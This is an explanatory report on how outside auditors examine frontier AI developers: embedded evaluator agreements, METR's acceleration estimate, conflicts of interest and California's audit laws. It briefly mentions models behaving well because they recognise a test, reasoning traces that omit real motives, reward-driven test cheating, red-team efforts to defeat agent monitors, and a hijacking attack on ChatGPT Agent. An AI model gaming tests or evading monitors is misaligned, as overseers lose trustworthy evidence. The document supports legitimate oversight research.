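The simplest way to examine a model is to give it prompts and record its answers. One harmful answer disproves a claim that the model never gives any, but finding none is weaker evidence that the model has no faults. If an auditor tries n prompts, drawn at random from the uses that matter, and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 prompts without a failure, the model could still fail in up to 0.3% of cases. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in normal use.

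Auditors learn more if they can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, negotiated this access for its audit at OpenAI. The text may show that a model gave an acceptable answer for a bad reason, for example because it recognised a test. It may also omit things that influenced the answer, so a harmless chain of thought does not prove that the model's reasons were good.

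With a model's weights, researchers can examine the model's internal activity for patterns that accompany a behaviour such as deception. This research, known as interpretability, could in principle reveal a tendency that no prompt has triggered, but its methods are still immature. Training records show which behaviour the company rewarded. If the company rewarded a model for passing tests regardless of how it passed them, an auditor has reason to look for cheating. Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, help the auditor work out when a behaviour appeared and whether a later fix removed it.

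Auditors can learn little about how a company makes decisions from its models and training records, so they also need access to its documents and staff. For its review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. When it first reviewed the February 2026 report, it had a version that included five passages Anthropic had redacted for the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists these materials, so readers at least know what kinds of private evidence METR saw.

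Staff can also point out problems that auditors had not thought to ask about. "They help you find your blind spots," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Auditors can also attack the company's safeguards directly. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and published their results in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, some of which an auditor who only read a description of the monitoring would probably have missed.

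Auditors with more access also have more material to review. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this as a reason not to treat the investigation as complete.

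### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. It may find that the system does not do what the company claims. It cannot rule out that the company left out something important, or that a serious risk lies elsewhere in the organisation.
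- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. It is more likely to notice that staff do not follow a written policy, but it cannot rule out that the company is hiding something.
- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and assesses the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Deception becomes harder, though the auditor cannot yet exclude it.
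- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company on any matter significant enough to affect the result.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a starting point for frontier developers generally, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

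No one can currently audit a frontier developer thoroughly enough to rule out serious deception. This may not matter much for many pledges, because companies often fall short through haste or carelessness, which a less thorough audit can detect. It matters more for pledges that a company has a strong motive to break secretly, such as a pledge not to use a dangerous model internally.

### The promise of employee-like access

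On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

A promise to give auditors "employee-like" access is vague, because a receptionist and a senior researcher see very different things. An outsider can verify the promise only after the company specifies which employees it means. In October METR proposed a standard for experiments on unreleased models, under which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

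On 15 October, Anthropic announced an arrangement that gives METR, an outside evaluator, access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story carried by CNA. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had recently become more open.

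On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The table compares three of the five arrangements. METR's terms at Anthropic come from CNA and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo's terms come from Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio and Mother Jones, and Transluce's come from its own post, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

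| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | No number given; OpenAI must approve each person |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Open | Internal systems, at roughly the level of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, including unreleased ones; checkpoints; relevant training data and test results; monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected alignment evaluations; transcripts; safety documents |
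| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything that OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | Anything else, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | No interviews listed in the terms |
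| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or practices | Two reports; what employees say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
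| Disputes | METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the content | Apollo may explain publicly how redactions or a refusal to confirm limit its conclusions | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board oversight committee, and can disclose restrictions that affected its conclusions |

CNA and UA.News describe METR's terms at Anthropic differently. CNA lists customer data, privileged information and model architecture as off limits, while UA.News says Anthropic can redact them. If METR can see the architecture but not publish it, it can still consider the architecture in its conclusions, but if it cannot see the architecture at all, it may miss a risk that depends on it.

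Anthropic offers these terms to only some evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

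Six people may also be too few, according to Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replies that such banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures that regulators have developed over decades. He thinks six researchers who also design their own tests would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. He still prefers this arrangement to none, but treats it as a pilot.

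According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will carry out two assessments at OpenAI, one of alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and one of monitoring. Both focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

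Goodfire will put interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. It will publish some of its findings, but the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, so the work is closer to technical consulting than to an audit. The work may well make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an audit about whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

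### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Von Arx told the US broadcaster NPR that all the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's rules on conversations, employees whom OpenAI has not approved can approach Apollo, but Apollo must bring in OpenAI before a substantive discussion. This could discourage staff from raising problems, such as complaints about management.

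Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. Mowshowitz calls the four assessors good choices and is glad that the programme exists, but he too concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He finds it plausible that OpenAI has met its obligation under the White House Accord, which requires an external auditor but not employee-like access. OpenAI's announcement cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz suspects that the company is retreating from the pledge.

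OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for a statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

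OpenAI has a point about informal conversations, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. It is reasonable for Apollo to seek confirmation before it publishes, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But the lack of an industry standard is a weak excuse for the narrow access, since Anthropic had agreed broader terms with METR a month earlier and Altman had promised to match Anthropic. The terms OpenAI announced in November fell short of that promise. OpenAI may still keep it, as Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

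### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR had already been working at Anthropic on a separate project when the two announced the embedded evaluators. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was concerned that if AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, extreme and dangerous abilities could emerge suddenly.

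METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and uncutnews carries them in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR's main questions included whether the abilities of Anthropic's internal models were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

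Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also gave METR data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on an index that combines many test results into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR calculated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95%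 confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on the method. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The result also depends on access to unreleased models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

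METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. People still directed the research and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

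The assessors could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

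Anthropic's public sentence conveyed more certainty than the company had, though it was not clearly false. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An outsider who saw only the public version could have confirmed that Anthropic had published its promised report, but could not have discovered how it differed from the private version.

### What readers can conclude when evidence is missing

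For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in METR's report lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

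Readers of such a report learn that people with relevant expertise saw the evidence and came to a particular conclusion. How much this should change a reader's mind depends on how likely those people were to reach the same conclusion if it were wrong. Suppose a reader initially thinks it is 50% likely that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. The reader believes METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened, and 20% of the time if it had not. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now be 80% confident:

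(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If the reader trusts METR less and puts the two chances at 60% and 40%, the report should raise their confidence only to 60%. If readers could see the evidence, they could look for mistakes in METR's reasoning instead of relying mostly on how much they trust METR.

There are good reasons to take METR's conclusion seriously. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports before, it was open about its uncertainty, and, according to its *Featured Research* page, it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together, so another capable team might have reached a different figure. The finding also may not have been bad for Anthropic, which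 was preparing to sell shares to the public, since some investors may welcome news that the company's progress has sped up.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

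The safety argument for the redactions is strong in this case, because the danger under study is rapid progress itself. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable. A second independent team could examine the same evidence and report whether it agreed. The company could also give the full report to someone who can act on it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though that committee is still part of the organisation under review.

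METR's newer agreement with Anthropic should allow fewer redactions. Press reports mention customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as categories that can be redacted. The figures on computing power and test scores that METR used in its November assessment do not obviously belong to any of these. If Anthropic redacts similar figures from METR's next report, readers will have reason to doubt that the categories are as narrow as the company announced.

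Missing evidence also makes it harder to hold Anthropic to its own policy. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood under the policy. If that analysis disagrees with Cotra's view, readers will be able to compare the two conclusions, but they won't be able to check the evidence METR had to leave out of its report.

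## Can auditors be independent of the companies that choose them?

Readers who cannot see the evidence behind an audit have to trust the auditor, and they have less reason to do so if the auditor would lose something by criticising the company. In many industries, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the next year it can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Even without bribery, an auditor known for leniency can then expect more work than a strict one.

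*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### Money, access and social ties

An AI auditor may depend financially on a developer through fees, shares or the prospect of a job. Some evaluators, including METR, have given up fees. Transluce is taking no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace.

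An auditor who works for free still needs access to the company's models, records and staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article carried by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. Access also affects what an evaluator can publish. METR needed the companies' cooperation for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and its attack on OpenAI's monitoring systems. If a developer shut METR out, METR would lose some of its most important work but no fees.

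Social ties are harder to measure. Frontier AI is a small field where evaluators and developers have often worked together, and some are friends. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, even an honest auditor with no financial stake may judge a friend's work too kindly.

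### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether auditors report more truthfully when the client no longer chooses and pays them. They ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, covering 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

Since 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to submit an audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification.

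The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably reported measurements they had not taken.

The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

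1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these re-checks but not when they would happen.
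4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At plants under the old system, auditors falsely reported readings below the legal limit in 29% of audits. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which probably drew less suspicion than much lower readings would have. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a drop of 23 percentage points.

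Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once. Even within the same firm, the new system led to higher reported pollution. This suggests that the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put these plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

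The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had a separate benefit.

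### What carries over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could contribute to a fund according to their size, and the fund could pay auditors at fixed rates and buy the computing they need. But only six companies signed the White House Accord. If contributions were voluntary, one large developer could damage the fund by leaving, so auditors might still hesitate to offend that developer.

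Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the first year and 34 in the second, and they all followed standard procedures. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and they specialise in different risks. With two or three candidates, a developer would often get its favourite by chance. Having an outside body choose the auditor would still help, because the developer could no longer replace one it found too strict.

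Re-checks would work for some AI evidence, since a second team could rerun a test on a saved copy of a model and compare the scores. An overall judgement about risk is harder to check than a pollution reading, because two honest teams could disagree as widely as METR's own estimates of Anthropic's acceleration differed under different methods. Paying auditors for accuracy might also encourage them to guess what the re-checkers would conclude.

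Gujarat also had a regulator that could act on the reports by ordering a plant to close or having its electricity cut off. Duflo and colleagues presume that plants reduced their pollution because they knew the regulator would receive more reliable information. More honest AI audits may have less effect on developers if no authority can act on them.

Embedded evaluators might be harder to prepare for than Gujarat's auditors because they would be at the developer every week. The auditors scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for the day.

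### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

In September 2026, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators and named METR as an example. Four days later, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges thought the proposal looked suspiciously like an attempt to evade oversight.

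METR has disclosed some of the ties, reporting that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some AI company staff. Gyges compares this with the legal rules for accountants, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges believes such rules would probably require METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

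METR's history helps explain its ties to AI companies. According to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026), it began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became a separate organisation in 2023. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff include former Anthropic employees.

METR accepts no funding from the AI companies whose models it evaluates, or from their employees. It relies mainly on donations, and in August 2026 it announced raising $71 million in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's fees to survive. Infobae lists Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's funders, alongside organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. However, the policy does not exclude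 other donors who might have a financial interest in AI companies.

Krell also raised the objection about staffing, which remains strong because a large budget does not quickly increase the number of people who can do the work. METR could recruit from AI companies, but that would add to the ties that worry Gyges.

The terms that Anthropic announced in October partly answer the objection about authority, since Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks. But METR's access depends on an agreement, and no law gives it a right to stay. Expelling METR after a harsh report would bring Anthropic bad publicity. Anthropic could punish METR more quietly by offering narrower access in their next negotiation, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether it was retaliating or had a legitimate security concern.

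In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and that its work on them consisted of informal pilots. It said that it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight, and that its priority was developing the science of evaluations. METR's work at Anthropic now goes well beyond those pilots, but that work does not give it an overseer's powers.

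METR has published criticism of Anthropic's reports, which is good evidence that it does not simply write what Anthropic wants. It is weaker evidence that METR would publish a finding that could stop a major release, because its past criticisms did not threaten one. METR looks fairly independent financially, but it depends on Anthropic for access and has close social ties to AI companies. Its reports are worth much more than a company's own assurances, but Gyges is right that they cannot replace oversight by someone Anthropic cannot remove.

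### Rules on conflicts of interest

Developers and evaluators have begun to define independence in writing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can fully meet the equity rule but can be only partly independent in its operations, because nobody can examine Anthropic's internal systems without Anthropic's cooperation.

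Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm. This raises the question of whether an evaluator should sell other services to the company it evaluates. US law restricts which other services financial auditors can sell to their clients, partly because an auditor might soften a report to protect a contract worth more than the audit.

OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the pilot and can screen them for conflicts of interest as well as for security. The screening could keep out someone with a stake in a rival, but it also gives OpenAI a say in who examines it. As a partial safeguard against OpenAI's control over access, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions.

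Transluce will also describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this standard has serious gaps. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks it is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

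He illustrates these gaps with a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave up.

A standard could easily close some of these gaps by requiring evaluators to disclose job offers and donors' holdings, and by imposing a cooling-off period before they can join a company they have evaluated. It is harder to write a rule against the hope of being invited back, which affects any evaluator who wants to continue the work. Strict rules about past employment would also exclude many of the people who know enough to find problems.

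### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to resident bank supervisors, and the comparison describes well how the evaluators might spend their time. Both work alongside employees, see internal records and can notice problems before they appear in a formal report.

US bank examiners work for public agencies. A bank cannot choose its examiner, dismiss one it dislikes or refuse to show its records, and the agency can order changes and impose fines. METR, by contrast, can report a dangerous practice at Anthropic but cannot order the company to stop it.

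The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its income from fees on those banks. These fees create less of a conflict of interest than ordinary audit fees because the agency sets them and a bank cannot withhold them after a bad report. The AI industry can therefore pay for audits without controlling them, if payment is compulsory and someone else chooses the auditors.

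METR does have one advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings, subject to limited redactions, while examiners' findings on individual banks are generally confidential. Public reports are valuable when no regulator is ready to act, but they put pressure on a company only if customers, investors or politicians respond.

### What California's two laws require

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) allows the state to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) requires anyone who carries out certain AI audits to register with the state. The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes.

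| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | People, academic institutions, nonprofits and companies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks | Any auditor who registers, for audits of controls that state law requires |
| Who approves them | The agency designates them, using criteria it must develop by 1 January 2028 | The agency registers them; registration is compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
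| Can the client pay? | Yes, at market rates, if payment does not depend on the result | Yes, if the payment is reasonable |
| Sanctions for auditors | Suspension or loss of the designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another enforcer |
| Duty on developers to be audited | None | None |

SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Designated organisations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on funding changes that could affect their independence. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

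Registration under AB 1405 is a weaker form of approval. An auditor must supply its contact details, any certifications and a description of its procedures, but the law requires no examination or minimum experience. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement. But the law requires an audit team to have the necessary skills, so the agency can act on incompetence after a complaint.

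AB 1405 has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor cannot take on an audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it cannot audit its own work. Individuals cannot seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. They also cannot work on the audit if the client employed them in the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for the subject under audit.

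An earlier draft would have banned auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor can start negotiating for a job with the client days after finishing an audit. The auditor may therefore have a reason to please the client during the audit, even if neither of them mentions a job until it is over.

The law also requires the auditor to give the client a report that identifies any important gaps in the auditor's access, but it does not require anyone to publish the report. Licensed accountants can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

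It is unclear how much of METR's current work would require registration. The rule covers audits of controls needed to comply with state law. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether Anthropic follows its framework may well require registration. METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating probably would not.

SB 813 offers developers only limited legal protection for having an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Earlier drafts offered much more protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) has another, under which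 courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

The legislature was probably right to drop these protections. A certificate could have protected developers against large claims, which would have given them a strong reason to seek certification but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law avoids this problem but gives developers little reason to get an audit. Illinois, by contrast, legally requires audits.

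### Beyond accreditation

Under accreditation, an official body decides who is qualified to audit. It can keep out incompetent auditors and punish dishonest ones, but the conflict of interest remains if developers still choose and pay their auditors. Gujarat's auditors were certified under the old system too, yet many of their reports were false. California's laws do not limit how many consecutive years an auditor can work for the same client, or require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests.

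A stronger system would have a public body assign auditors and pay them from compulsory contributions. The law would also have to require developers to admit whichever auditor the body chose, because otherwise they could refuse. The body could keep a small list of qualified teams, exclude those with serious conflicts of interest and rotate the rest. It could also send a second team to repeat the most important tests.

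Few reforms have gone this far. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. After accounting scandals in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who can audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. Three former chairmen of the country's securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement.

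Legal liability would give auditors another reason to be careful. If people harmed by an AI system could sue an auditor who had negligently approved it, a lenient report might cost the auditor more than it gained in future business. But an AI disaster could cause far more damage than a nonprofit such as METR could pay for. That risk might drive good auditors out of the field or lead them to write reports so cautious that readers learn little from them. A narrower rule could punish auditors who knowingly make false statements or hide conflicts of interest, without making them liable for every risk they fail to predict.

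## Can a pledge to submit models to evaluation be verified?

Companies that will not open their records to an auditor may still promise to have their models tested. This looks like an easy promise to verify, since a test either took place or did not. But a company that promises to submit its models to evaluation could mean any of the following:

1. Someone will run a test.
2. They will run it before release.
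3. The test will be thorough.
4. The company will act on the result.

A statement from the tester is good evidence that a test took place, and better than one from the company. To establish that the test happened before release, outsiders also need to know when the tester got access and what the company means by "release". *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a launch in stages that began on 3 September. If "release" means the last stage of such a launch, a company can keep its promise even if the test takes place when many customers already have the model.

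Readers can judge how thorough an evaluation was if the tester publishes the number of runs, the time and computing power available, the risks covered and the safeguards that were on, but there is no agreed standard to compare these with. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), said older methods look only at an AI agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight. These methods can miss a serious mistake the agent made before reaching that result.

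It is hardest to show that an evaluation result changed a company's decision. The company may have delayed a model for other reasons, or may have been right to release it. The best evidence is a rule, published before the test, that states which results will stop a release.

A test can also change a product after release. In July 2025 the US government's testing centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. It later combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, in an attack that succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI cites the case as an example of outside testing leading to fixes.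 The case also shows why tests need to be thorough, since a tester who had stopped earlier would have reported the flaws as harmless.

### Who tests for governments

The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

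In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more influence and money.

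Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate scheme that includes classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before release (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan. Accounts differ on whether the 30 days end when a model is released to other trusted partners (Mondaq, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*) or at its broader release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026).

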